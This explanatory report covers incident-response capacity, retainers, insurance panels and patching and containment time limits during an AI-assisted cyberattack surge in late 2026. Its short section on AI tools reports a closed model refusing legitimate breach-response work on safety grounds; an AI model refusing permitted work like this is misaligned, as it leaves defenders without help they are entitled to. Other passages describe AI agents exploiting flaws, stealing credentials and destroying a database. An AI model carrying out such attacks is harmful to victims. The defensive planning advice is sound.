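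There is also direct evidence that help can run out. EconoTimes cites an NBC News report of 9 November in which executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll, three of the best-known response firms, said that some organisations seeking emergency help had been turned away. NBC did not say how many. Marsh, an insurance broker, said that incidents were increasing faster than firms could hire and train responders. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that at Palo Alto Networks, another large security company, even the subcontractors were fully booked.

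### What response firms saw in October 2026

In November, Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms about the previous month, which people in the security industry call "Black October". Most reported large increases in breaches, and many put the rise between 30% and 100% (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026).

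| Firm | What it counted | Change in October | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Fivefold increase | Not given |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or similar periods |
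| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41%, with severe incidents level | Not given for severe incidents; October 2025 for the total |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | Flat | October 2025 |

Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June, according to its chief executive, Guy Segal. They included an American firm facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company and several European companies. Segal did not give the number, which may have been small.

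The firms that saw less of a surge are just as relevant to planning. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 described a year-long rise in volume, mostly in lower-level intrusions, and was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier, but its billable hours rose by 23%, so each incident seems to have taken more work.

Some reports leave out these differences. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) opens with security firms saying that breaches have doubled since last year. But a doubling is the top of the range that many firms gave, and some were comparing October with the rest of 2026.

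### Whether AI caused the surge

The survey results call for caution because the firms surveyed sell response services, and news of a shortage encourages customers to sign contracts. The shortage is still fairly credible, because Rapid7, Sophos and Huntress gave less alarming figures even though they sell similar services, and Sygnia admitted turning away paying work. The survey is much weaker evidence that AI caused the shortage.

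Some firms counted requests for help and others counted incidents handled, and either count can misstate a surge. Counts of requests can exaggerate it, because a victim that three firms turn away may appear in the records of all three. Counts of incidents handled can understate it, because a firm at capacity cannot take more cases.

Sabin reports that GuidePoint was dealing with ransomware gangs that had returned from a summer lull. Some increase over the 2026 average would therefore be normal in autumn. Comparisons with October 2025 avoid this problem. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that Marsh's clients had 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. This rise could also be partly seasonal. Meredith Schnur of Marsh attributed "a significant number" of the incidents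 to AI without giving a percentage.

AI also added to October's workload through defenders' own discoveries, even where no attacker had used it. Researchers had used AI to find old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, and European governments took sites offline on 21 October. Customers then wanted to know whether they were exposed. Sabin says a team at the security firm Armadin spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work.

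To show that AI-driven attacks caused the surge, responders would need to record in each case whether an AI agent had chosen and run the attacker's commands, using the same test every month. CrowdStrike, Google and Mandiant have identified individual intrusions of this kind, but EconoTimes points out that these cases do not show that AI explains the wider workload. AI probably accounts for a good part of the rise, since the NCSC has also seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but nobody has measured how much.

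The cause matters to a planner mainly because it affects how long the surge will last. A scare over one set of flaws should pass within weeks, whereas cheap attack agents will remain available. Some of the defenders Sabin interviewed expect the current struggle to last 12 to 18 months. An organisation could reasonably budget for higher demand throughout 2027 but meet the least certain part of it with contracts it can end, rather than permanent posts.

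### The case for hardening first

Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, thinks organisations already rely too much on people who react to attacks. He argues that many use a monitoring team in place of a sound network. The worst of them, he says, buy a monitoring service just to meet an insurance form's requirements. They then turn on every alert their security products offer, and the monitoring team is overwhelmed by false alarms while real intruders carry on.

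Hiring more analysts would not fix this, because the delay often comes after the monitoring team has raised an incident, when other departments discuss what to do. Hutchins says the whole process can take days. He makes the same objection to AI products that read alerts faster, since reading an alert in a second saves very little time if the organisation takes half an hour to act on it.

He would spend the money on measures that take away what the attacker needs. For example, Windows can give every machine a different local administrator password, so that a password stolen from one laptop does not unlock the others. Firewall rules can stop staff computers from connecting to each other, which most of them never need to do. These measures work at any hour and against any number of attackers, and the monitoring team has fewer intruders to deal with.

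Hutchins gives no figures for how many organisations make this mistake. He wrote before the autumn's attacks, when he believed that few criminals had adopted AI, but his argument does not depend on that belief, because a team that was already losing to human attackers will lose more often if attackers have become faster and more numerous.

Someone who accepts most of this can still argue for response spending because hardening takes time and never finishes, and intrusions will happen in the meantime. A hardened network can stop one model but be breached by the next, as AISI's was. Attackers who get through good controls tend to be more capable, so each remaining incident is likely to need more work. An organisation can usually still patch a server in the week of an incident, but it can't hire and train a responder that quickly.

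His criticism also applies more to monitoring than to the rest of incident response, because better passwords do not help an organisation work out what an intruder took or rebuild a failed server.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Four of the five practical actions in the Five Eyes statement are hardening (exposing fewer systems, patching faster, dealing with unsupported systems and tightening access), and the fifth is preparing for incidents. Hutchins's assumed-breach tests start from the idea that an attacker will get in, and he wants clear signs of credential theft to trigger automatic isolation of the machine and a lock on the account, because "you can't un-ransom a network". Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, finds that many incidents begin with preventable weaknesses, but that the speed of recovery depends on segmentation, backups and effective response. Mushahwar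 and Overton report in *Frontier AI models and cybersecurity readiness* that in May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury told UK financial firms to work on access management and faster handling of flaws as well as response and recovery.

The main disagreement is about where to spend additional money once the basic controls are in place. An organisation's own incidents and test results can often settle it. If testers got in through an old, unpatched server, the money should go to hardening. If an alert fired at 2 a.m. and nobody acted until 9 a.m., spending on response capacity would address the problem more directly.

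### A capacity calculation

Suppose a team has ten responders who work in pairs, and each incident occupies a pair for ten days. Each pair can finish three incidents in a 30-day month, so the five pairs can finish 15. When 12 incidents arrive a month, the team can handle them all with a fifth of its time to spare. If the number rises to 24, the team can still finish 15, and the backlog grows by 9 a month.

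After one month at 24 cases, a new victim joins a queue of nine and waits about 18 days for a pair. If demand then falls back to 12 cases a month, the team can clear only three queued cases each month, so the queue lasts another three months.

The result depends on the size of each incident as well as the number:

| Incidents in a month | Work for each | Days of work needed (300 available) | Unfinished after a month |
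|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two people for ten days | 240 | 0 |
| 12 | 23% more than that | 295 | 0 |
| 18 | Two people for ten days | 360 | 3 |
| 24 | Two people for ten days | 480 | 9 |
| 12 | Five people for ten days | 600 | 6 |

The second row applies Sophos's increase in billable hours. The number of incidents is unchanged, but the team has lost nearly all its spare capacity. The last row uses the low end of a range from Palo Alto Networks, whose head of incident response, Troy Bettencourt, told Sabin that investigations one consultant could once handle now need five to 20 people. At 20, the ten responders could not fully staff one investigation. Bettencourt was presumably talking about the larger cases, but a planner who counts only incidents will miss growth in the work each one requires.

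The example also overstates capacity, because it has everyone working every day of the month. If each person works 21 days, the team can finish only ten or eleven incidents, so 12 a month is already too many. A team can hide this gap with overtime for a while. Bettencourt's staff are burning out, and he described the workload as "a continuous grind that increases".

Incidents also arrive at an uneven pace. If they come at random, with an average of 12 a month, and the team turns away any that arrive while all five pairs are busy, it will refuse about 20% of them, or two or three victims a month. At 24 a month it will refuse about 48%, or eleven or twelve, so doubling demand increases refusals almost fivefold. Sygnia's experience on 29 October is therefore consistent with a much smaller rise in attacks than the number of rejected victims might suggest.

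The team could handle 24 incidents a month by adding six responders or by cutting the time per incident from ten days to just over six. Alternatively, the organisations it serves could improve their controls enough to prevent nine of the incidents. In practice a mixture is likely to be cheapest. The team should aim for more than the minimum, because 16 responders would leave it no slack. Keeping the original fifth in reserve would take 20.

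These numbers suit a response firm or a very large company. A more typical organisation might have three serious incidents a year, each lasting ten days. If they start at random times, a new one will begin while another is open about once every four years, or about once a year if there are six incidents a year. Overlaps roughly quadruple when the number of incidents doubles, and they become more common still if one flaw lets several attackers in during the same week. An organisation that has only dealt with one incident at a time should therefore plan for two at once.

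### Employing responders

An organisation's own staff can start at once, already know which systems matter, and are the only responders it can be sure of in a surge. But they are expensive, especially at night. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people once holidays and sickness are included.

Between incidents, those people can remove exposed services, fix the weaknesses found in the last test and check that backups restore, which is the work Hutchins wants organisations to pay for. An organisation can also train system administrators to help in an emergency, as Palo Alto Networks does when it moves employees from other projects into incident response. The organisation should decide beforehand which of the administrators' normal duties will stop during an emergency.

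AI tools may let the same staff handle more incidents, particularly by searching logs and drafting timelines. They are worth testing on realistic evidence first, so that a response team doesn't discover during an incident that a model refuses the work. Forlini reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its July breach only after a closed model had refused because of its safeguards.

### What a retainer promises

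Retainers differ in how much help they reserve. IDC (2025), a market research company, found that many firms sell retainers in tiers, with lower hourly rates and better response-time terms in the more expensive tiers. According to Marsh's account in EconoTimes, retainer customers may receive priority, while organisations without a retainer may get only "best-efforts" help, which depends on who is free.

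A retainer gives a customer priority over non-customers, but that priority is worth less when many of the firm's regular customers call at once. GuidePoint's fivefold increase in calls came from regular customers. A firm can sell far more retainers than it has teams because few customers need help in a normal month, which also keeps retainers affordable. The buyer should find out what the firm does when many customers need help at the same time.

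| Contract term | What it may mean in a surge | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A response within a few hours | Someone returns the call | A time by which a stated number of investigators will start work |
| Priority service | A place in the queue behind other retainer customers | The number of customers per team, and how the firm ranks them |
| Prepaid hours | Tests and training have already used them | A minimum number of hours kept for incidents |
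| Extra staff from subcontractors | The subcontractors are also full | Proof that the subcontractors have reserved staff |
| A guaranteed response time | A small refund if the firm misses it | The right to hire another firm immediately |

Incident response firms encourage customers to use prepaid hours before anything goes wrong. Kroll's retainer, for example, includes credits for preventive work. This is good value in a quiet year, but an organisation that uses all its credits this way may have none left for an incident later in the year.

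A second retainer with a different firm gives some protection, but less if both firms use the same subcontractors. The organisation should also give each firm the network diagrams, contacts and access arrangements it would need in advance. Otherwise, investigators may spend the first day of a reserved ten-day investigation finding out who can create an account for them.

### Insurers' panels

Many cyber-insurance policies come with a panel, a list of law firms, investigators and other specialists that the insurer has approved. *When systems go dark*, by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that a typical policy covers the cost of investigating an incident and restoring systems, and that panel firms can do the work. It also recommends checking every other policy the organisation holds, since some may cover part of the loss.

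An insurer's panel is a list of approved suppliers and does not guarantee that any of them will be free. Marsh said in November that a firm's place on a panel does not mean the insurer has reserved its capacity. Kroll's *Cyber insurance services* states that Kroll is on more than 50 panels, so the customers of 50 insurers may all be relying partly on the same investigators. Because panels overlap in this way, adding up the firms on several of them would greatly overstate the help available.

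The procedure can also cause delays. Coalition's *Cyber Incident?* (2026), an insurer's notice to its larger US customers, allows them to engage panel firms once they have reported an incident in writing. The available firms depend on the policy and can change, so a plan that names a firm from last year's list may send staff to one that the insurer no longer approves. An organisation whose email is down needs another way to give notice, and it should keep the policy number and the insurer's telephone number on paper.

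The consultancy Oliver Wyman advises organisations to check in advance that their insurer has approved their preferred firms. An organisation should now also ask its insurer what happens if every firm on its panel is busy. The most useful answer is written permission to hire any qualified firm after a fixed number of hours, at an agreed hourly rate that the insurer will pay.

Some newer insurance policies spare victims from having to cover the early costs of a response themselves. In June 2026, Marsh announced terms with five insurers that let the insurers pay approved response firms directly. This could keep a small company solvent in the first weeks, but it does not increase the number of responders.

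### Help from similar organisations

Organisations can also agree to lend each other staff, as electricity companies have long done after storms. US electricity companies have a similar scheme for cyber incidents. These agreements cost little, and the borrowed staff may understand specialised equipment that a general response firm rarely sees.

The weakness of an agreement to lend staff is that similar organisations often run the same software. If a flaw in that software causes the surge, every member may need help in the same week and none will have staff to lend. This is less likely if members use different suppliers or work in different regions. Members should also expect visiting staff to be allowed to do only some tasks. Few organisations will let a competitor's employee search their email, but many would welcome extra people to rebuild laptops.

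A mutual aid agreement has to settle confidentiality, liability, pay and access before anyone needs help. It should also let members refuse requests, since no organisation will send away its only responder during an attack on its own network. Planners should therefore not count mutual aid towards their minimum capacity.

### Deciding which incident comes first

When incidents outnumber responders, it is usually better to rank them by the harm that further delay would cause than to take them in order of arrival. Order of arrival is simple, but it can leave an active intruder alone while the team writes up an old theft.

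Suppose three reports arrive on the same morning. An intruder is using an administrator's account, ransomware has encrypted one warehouse server that staff have already disconnected, and a customer database copied three weeks ago has appeared for sale. The administrator's account should come first, because the intruder could reach the whole network within the hour. The server can wait if the warehouse can work on paper. The database theft may prove the most expensive of the three, but most of the harm has already happened, so its technical investigation can start later. A lawyer should still review the theft that day, since there may be legal deadlines for reporting it. Any danger to people's safety would override this order.

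In a surge, containing every incident before fully investigating any of them makes a large difference. In the capacity example, suppose that a pair of responders spends one day containing each incident and the remaining nine days on investigation and recovery. With 24 incidents in a month, the team could contain all of them in 48 person-days and use the remaining 252 to finish 14 cases. If it finished each case before starting another, it would complete 15, only one more, and nobody would be dealing with the intruder in the other nine. The calculation assumes that containment holds, so someone has to keep watching the cases that are waiting.

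The plan should name a person and a deputy to decide the order in which incidents are handled, because system owners will each argue for their own system. They should re-rank incidents as facts emerge, since first reports are often wrong. A low-ranked incident should move up after a set time, or it may wait forever.

Two quick checks can shorten the queue. The team should find out whether an alarming report applies to software the organisation runs, because many of the supposed PHP exploits did not work. It should also compare new incidents with open ones before assigning a separate pair, because one attacker with many agents may be behind several of them. If two subsidiaries report the same unfamiliar tool, one pair can probably handle both.

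### What a small organisation can do

A business with 30 employees cannot keep a responder on duty at night and may not be able to afford a good retainer, but it can have software take the first steps. Hutchins notes that almost every endpoint detection product can isolate a machine automatically, without AI. Such a product is probably the best use of the company's response budget. The owner has to authorise automatic isolation in advance and accept that it will sometimes disconnect an employee who has done nothing wrong.

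Many small organisations pay an outside company to run their computers. They should ask that company whether it will answer at weekends, what it may disconnect without permission and whether response work costs extra. If the attacker came in through the IT company, all its customers will be calling at once, so a small organisation also needs someone else to call, such as its insurer's emergency line or a response firm on a low-cost retainer.

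The plan can be short, but it should list who can decide to disconnect systems, which systems to restore first, and how to reach staff, suppliers, the insurer and the bank without using the company's email. Oliver Wyman recommends choosing and testing a separate way to communicate, since many attacks disable email and office phones. For a small firm, a messaging group on personal phones and a printed contact list may be enough. Organisations can start from the NCSC's response and recovery framework, which the agency released in July, according to *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* (Muncaster, 2026).

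A small organisation should also work out how it would operate if no specialist could come for two or three weeks, about as long as the wait in the capacity example. It might take orders by phone, pay staff the same amount as last month or borrow a few clean laptops. Paying a ransom may not avoid the wait. Segal told Reuters about an American firm that tried to pay a ransomware gang in October. The gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity.

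## Setting time limits for patching and containment

Responders, whether employees, contractors or software, can limit the damage only if they act in time. A response plan should therefore set two time limits. The patching limit runs from the disclosure of a flaw until the organisation has fixed it on every system. The containment limit runs from the first alert about an intruder until the intruder can no longer spread or act.

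### How fast organisations patch

The most useful data cover the list of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives Verizon's results for more than 13,000 organisations. These organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

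These figures probably count different things. They seem to conflict because a median of 43 days implies that half the fixes were complete by then. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that Qualys, a security company, contributed more than a billion patching records to the analysis. The records show what share of "instances" remained open each week after CISA listed a flaw. If an instance is one flaw on one machine, an organisation that patches 99 of its 100 affected servers has closed 99% of its instances but has not fully fixed the flaw. The stricter measure, which counts only full fixes, matters more because an attacker needs just one unpatched server.

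Most organisations patch far more slowly than the official limits of 48 hours (Essential Eight) or 14 days (Cyber Essentials) allow. Computer Weekly quotes Patrick Münch of the security company Mondoo, who says Verizon found 60 to 70% of the listed flaws still open a week after detection. Mondoo's research found that 62% of teams fix flaws manually and only 2% have fully automated the work.

The median organisation also had more listed flaws to patch, with 16 in 2025 compared with 11 in 2024. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, a typical organisation may have fixed the same number of flaws in both years. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an overall percentage, but it suggests that teams were already fixing as many flaws as they could.

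AI probably didn't cause the decline. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding. The problem has probably become worse since, because AI is now adding to the number of flaws. But 16 a year is only about one every three weeks, so an organisation can treat each as an emergency and handle the rest on its normal schedule.

### How soon attackers use a new flaw

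Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. This fairly describes the fastest cases, but planners need to know how common they are.

CERT-EU's *Security Advisories* (2026) provides a rough answer. CERT-EU, the EU's cyber agency, published 22 advisories on serious flaws between January and 18 November 2026. In six of them (27%), it reported that attackers were already exploiting a flaw within a day of the vendor's announcement. That share is close to the 29% of listed flaws that came under attack before disclosure in the analysis Verizon cited. In three more, it reported exploitation between about a week and two months after the fix. It reported no confirmed exploitation in the other 13, although attacks may have begun after it wrote them.

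| Product | Vendor's announcement | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco SD-WAN | 25 February | Since 2023 |
| Citrix NetScaler | 27 September | Already under way |
| Microsoft SharePoint | 14 July | Soon after exploit code appeared on 20 July |
| Windows Netlogon | 12 May | Under way by 10 June |
| Nginx | 18 November | None reported that day |

CERT-EU chooses flaws it considers dangerous, so the share would be lower across all flaws. But for about a quarter of the serious ones, even an instant patch would have come too late for some victims. An organisation has to rely on its other controls against those attacks, then check whether anyone got in before it patched.

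For the remaining flaws, the patch can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what changed. Models can now do much of this work, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. A patching limit of several weeks made sense when the comparison took a specialist that long.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. In October 2026 the language's developers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

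| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | First exploitation attempts |
| 20 October | PHP's developers announce that a fix is coming |
| 21 October, 13:30 UTC | They release the fix |
| 22 October | Attempts reach the millions |
| 23–24 October | An attacker breaches most of 24 firewalls found later |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaws to its list |
| 29 October | US federal agencies' deadline to patch |

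*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the early attempts to 17 October, which shows that some attackers knew about the flaws before the public did. Most attackers started when the flaws were announced. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) gives counts from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts over the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands within 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands after two hours.

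Successful attacks took longer. On the first day, Greig (2026) warned in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that most attackers could use AI to create a working exploit in under an hour. The security company watchTowr was already seeing attempts with various AI-written tools, but none had worked. A research team at the startup Tolmo built a working exploit in less than a day. On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had still seen no break-ins, and the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency told Politico he had expected attackers to move much faster.

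The best-documented successful attacks came two to three days after the fix. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes findings by the security company Dream about an attacker it believes is Chinese. The attacker found about 19,000 internet-facing firewalls, narrowed them to 240 by country and software version, and breached 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Dream found signs that the attacker had used Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi. It is unclear how much of the work these models did, so the campaign is best described as AI-assisted. Another company, GreyNoise, had recorded at least six successful exploitations by 29 October.

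On these dates, an organisation that met ASD's 48-hour limit would have finished patching on 23 October, just as the firewall breaches were starting. CISA gave federal agencies three days from when it listed the flaws, which set a deadline of 29 October (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*), after the breaches. Cyber Essentials would have allowed until 4 November. However, the firewall owners may have been unable to meet any of these limits, because they depended on their vendor to build PHP's fix into the firewall software.

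### An emergency patching procedure

The procedure should start when an organisation learns of a critical flaw, even if no patch exists yet. PHP's developers gave less than a day's notice, but that was enough time to find out which servers were at risk.

Finding the affected systems is often the hardest step. Joviane Jardim of the security company Detectify told Greig that an organisation that knows where all its PHP is running faces "an afternoon of updates", but that the danger lies in forgotten systems, such as an old marketing site or a device with PHP built in. The search also has to continue after the first day. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Oracle added its Secure Backup product to its list of affected products on 26 October, five days after the fix, while Cisco was still investigating several of its own. Someone should check the vendors'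 lists daily until they stop changing.

The next step is to rank the systems. CERT-EU consistently puts internet-facing systems first. Among these, a server that holds customer data or administrators' credentials should come before one that holds only public pages. An internal system can usually wait a little longer, but an intruder already inside the network could reach it.

Shielding means making a flaw harder to reach without fixing it, for example with a firewall rule that blocks known attack patterns or allows connections only from staff. Cloudflare released such rules on the first day. They are quick to apply and easy to remove, but an attacker may write an exploit that the patterns miss. Dream's attacker had built an exploit to get past a particular firewall. Shielding should therefore protect systems until they are patched, and the time limit for patching should stay the same.

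Patching quickly can break things, and Lake notes that testing takes time. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, a good compromise is to save a copy of the system, patch one server, check the few functions the business most needs and then patch the rest. If the patch causes problems, the organisation can restore the saved copy. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that smaller firms tend to patch more slowly because they lack the budget for a dedicated team. Automatic updates are usually better for these firms, even though an update will occasionally break something.

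Some systems will never get a patch. PHP's developers fix only version 8.2 and newer, and Jardim estimates that roughly half of PHP websites run older versions. The owner of such a site has to upgrade PHP, put the site behind a login that blocks outsiders, or switch it off.

The time limits below are a judgement based on the PHP case and CERT-EU's advisories. They are stricter than most official ones.

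| Situation | Shield or disconnect | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing, with attacks under way or a working exploit | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Internet-facing and critical, with no known exploit | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Internal and critical | 48 hours | 7 days |
| Internet-facing, with no patch available | 4 hours | Keep disconnected or shielded until a patch or replacement exists |

### Whether to take a website offline

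CERT-EU advised organisations that could not patch in time to consider disconnecting their internet-facing applications. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists many that did, most of which had seen no attack on their own systems. Germany's federal IT provider took several websites down, France's interior ministry took down the sites of local prefectures, and Finland's state IT centre shut the government's public web services. In the Netherlands, the sites of the Port of Rotterdam, many hospitals and the five largest political parties were among those that went offline. A Danish school communication platform also went offline.

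Many of these shutdowns probably prevented nothing, since officials had confirmed no break-ins by the next day. They were still reasonable, because the operators knew that the flaws were severe and that a fix was hours away, but did not know that the exploit would be hard to build.

Planners can work out in advance whether a shutdown is worthwhile. Suppose that taking a site down for six hours costs $5,000 and a breach would cost $500,000. The shutdown is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than one percentage point. If the fix were two weeks away, the shutdown would cost $280,000 at the same rate and would have to lower the chance by more than 56 points, so shielding would nearly always be better. The harm from a shutdown also depends on what the site does. A hospital can manage for a day without its public information pages, but perhaps not without the system that patients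 use to report symptoms.

The plan should name who may make this decision at night and list the sites that can go down without further discussion.

### Checking for earlier compromise

A patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. On 22 of the 24 firewalls in Dream's report, the attacker only planted a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on the server later. An owner who patched on 25 October and did nothing else would have left the web shell in place.

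The search should therefore cover the period before disclosure, going back at least to 17 October for the PHP flaws. Attackers had used the Cisco SD-WAN flaw since 2023, and few organisations would have logs that go back that far. Responders should look for new files in web folders, new accounts, unexpected scheduled tasks and connections to unfamiliar addresses. They should also save logs and a copy of the disk before patching, because an update can overwrite evidence.

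Investigators can easily blame the wrong flaw for a breach. On 23 October, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, linked a breach at a European government agency to the PHP flaws, but it withdrew the claim two days later, Alspach reports. The attack had involved a vulnerable PHP application, but the researchers could not confirm how the intruder first got in. A team that makes this mistake may patch one flaw while the intruder still has another way in.

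The organisation should keep its list of affected systems up to date after the emergency, so that it can start work on later flaws at once. On 23 October, the PHP project disclosed a third flaw, which affected only unusual configurations and required administrators to change settings. A month later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another way to run code through PHP.

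### How fast intruders move

The most common benchmark for the containment limit is CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminal intrusions, which fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. Palo Alto Networks has reported attackers getting from first access to data theft in as little as 72 minutes, but MalwareTech cites a CrowdStrike case in which it took four minutes.

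Many intruders would still break out before an organisation that takes 29 minutes to contain them could do so. Breakout times cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few very slow intrusions can pull the average well above the typical time. CrowdStrike's average does not show how the times are spread, so suppose, as an illustration, that the average is 29 minutes and that an intruder who has not yet broken out is equally likely to do so in any given minute.

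| Time from foothold to containment | Share of intruders contained before breakout |
|---|---|
| 62 minutes | 12% |
| 29 minutes | 37% |
| 8 minutes | 76% |
| 3 minutes | 90% |

On this assumption, a team that matches the average time will be too slow to stop 63% of intruders. The real percentages will differ, but the team should still be too slow for most wherever a few slow cases raise the average. The table also assumes that an alert fires as soon as the intruder arrives. If the first alert comes 20 minutes later, an eight-minute response finishes 28 minutes after the intruder arrives.

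Containing an intruder after breakout still reduces the damage, but responders have more machines to isolate and are less certain that they have found them all. An intruder who has reached a second machine may need hours more to find valuable data or prepare ransomware. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's hardened network took more than five hours.

### Whether AI caused the fall in breakout times

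Hutchins argues that breakout times were falling steadily before generative AI was in wide use. CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled" attackers, but Hutchins says it offered little evidence linking this to faster breakouts. He also thinks the usual route from one computer to a whole network is simple enough for an ordinary script to follow, and a script runs much faster than a language model.

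CrowdStrike's annual reports support only part of this argument. The average breakout time was 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so only the first fall clearly predates it. That fall was also the smallest, at 14%, compared with 26%, 23% and 40% in the following years. The figures are therefore consistent with AI speeding up an existing trend, particularly in 2025, but also with criminals buying better tools or CrowdStrike detecting more of the fast intrusions.

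There is now at least one clear case of an AI agent carrying out a whole attack. SC Media UK's *How AI Changes Incident Response* quotes Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig on the attack, called JADEPUFFER. Someone directed an agent at a vulnerable target, and it exploited the flaw, stole and reused credentials, moved to other systems, destroyed a database and wrote the ransom note. This shows that the steps Hutchins described as mostly manual no longer need a person. It does not show that agents are faster than skilled criminals, and Claude took up to four hours to gain a foothold in the 2025 espionage campaign.

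AI probably had little to do with the fall up to 2023 and may have contributed after that, but nobody has separated its effect from those of other causes.

The answer would affect forecasts more than the plan, because a process that takes an hour is too slow in either case. If the average keeps falling by 40% a year, as in 2025, it will be about 11 minutes in 2027. If it falls by about 21% a year, the average rate from 2021 to 2024, it will be about 18 minutes.

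### Where the time goes after an alert

Suppose at 2 a.m. software detects someone copying stored passwords from a laptop's memory. The times below are invented but plausible for a company with a monitoring team on duty.

| Step | Usual process | With pre-authorised isolation |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the monitoring team | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Triage (checking whether the alert is real) | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
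| Escalation to the incident manager | 15 minutes | – |
| Approval by the system owner or an executive | 30 minutes | – |
| Isolating the laptop and locking the account | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |

Escalation and approval account for 45 of the 54 minutes saved. An AI product that made triage instant but changed nothing else would only cut the total to 52 minutes. The usual process would finish just before a thief who needs 72 minutes to steal data, but only if the executive answers the phone. If the call goes unanswered for half an hour, the thief would finish first.

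In the faster version, an analyst or an automatic rule checks only that management has approved immediate action for that type of alert. The investigation happens after the laptop is off the network. A fully automatic rule could bring the total time below two minutes.

None of this helps if the alert never fires, or fires days late, as it did in AISI's own incident in July. An organisation should therefore separately record the time from the first suspicious activity to the first alert. Otherwise it may believe it responded quickly when the intrusion was already old.

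### Which actions to authorise in advance

An action is suitable for advance approval if it is quick to reverse and a mistake would do little harm. Suitability also depends on the kind of alert. Alerts about stolen credentials suit the automatic isolation that Hutchins recommends, because ordinary staff rarely trigger them by accident. A login from an unusual city is much weaker evidence of an attack, because the user may be travelling.

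| Action | Where to authorise it | Cost of a false alarm | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Automatically for staff computers; by the analyst on duty for ordinary servers | One person stops work, or one service stops | Release it from the security console |
| Lock an account and end its sessions | Staff and administrator accounts, except a closely guarded emergency account | The owner cannot log in | Unlock it after calling the owner on a known number |
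| Block an outside address | The whole network | A website or supplier becomes unreachable | Remove the rule |
| Take a website offline | Sites with no urgent function | Lost visits or sales | Put the site back once it is safe |
| Disconnect a supplier | Suppliers whose work can wait a day | Delayed work | Reconnect after both sides have checked |
| Switch off an internal AI tool | Any tool with access to email, code or customer data | Staff do the work by hand | Restart it with fewer permissions |

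Organisations should usually isolate a machine and lock its user's account at the same time. Hutchins describes teams wiping the machine that raised the alert without noticing that the intruder has already used stolen credentials to move to another. Locking the account temporarily blocks this movement, but the organisation will still have to replace the credentials later. Isolation should also cut the machine off from the internet, so the intruder cannot keep controlling it or sending data out.

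Accounts used by programs need separate treatment because locking one may stop payroll or the online shop, and the analyst on duty may not know what it will affect. The organisation should list what depends on each of these accounts and approve automatic locking only for those it can do without for a few hours.

The cost of false alarms is easy to estimate. If a rule wrongly isolates 20 laptops a month and each employee loses an hour of work worth $50, the rule costs $12,000 a year. It pays for itself if it prevents at least one $1 million intrusion every 83 years. If the same rule wrongly isolates a sales server 20 times a month, and each hour-long outage costs $20,000, it costs $4.8 million a year. Automatic isolation is worthwhile for the laptops, but not for the server unless someone can make the rule far more accurate.

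Before switching a rule on, an organisation can run it for a month in a mode that only logs the actions it would have taken. The organisation can then count the false alarms, and will often find a backup program or testing tool that behaves like an attacker. It should fix or exempt that program, and keep any exemption narrow because an intruder may try to use it.

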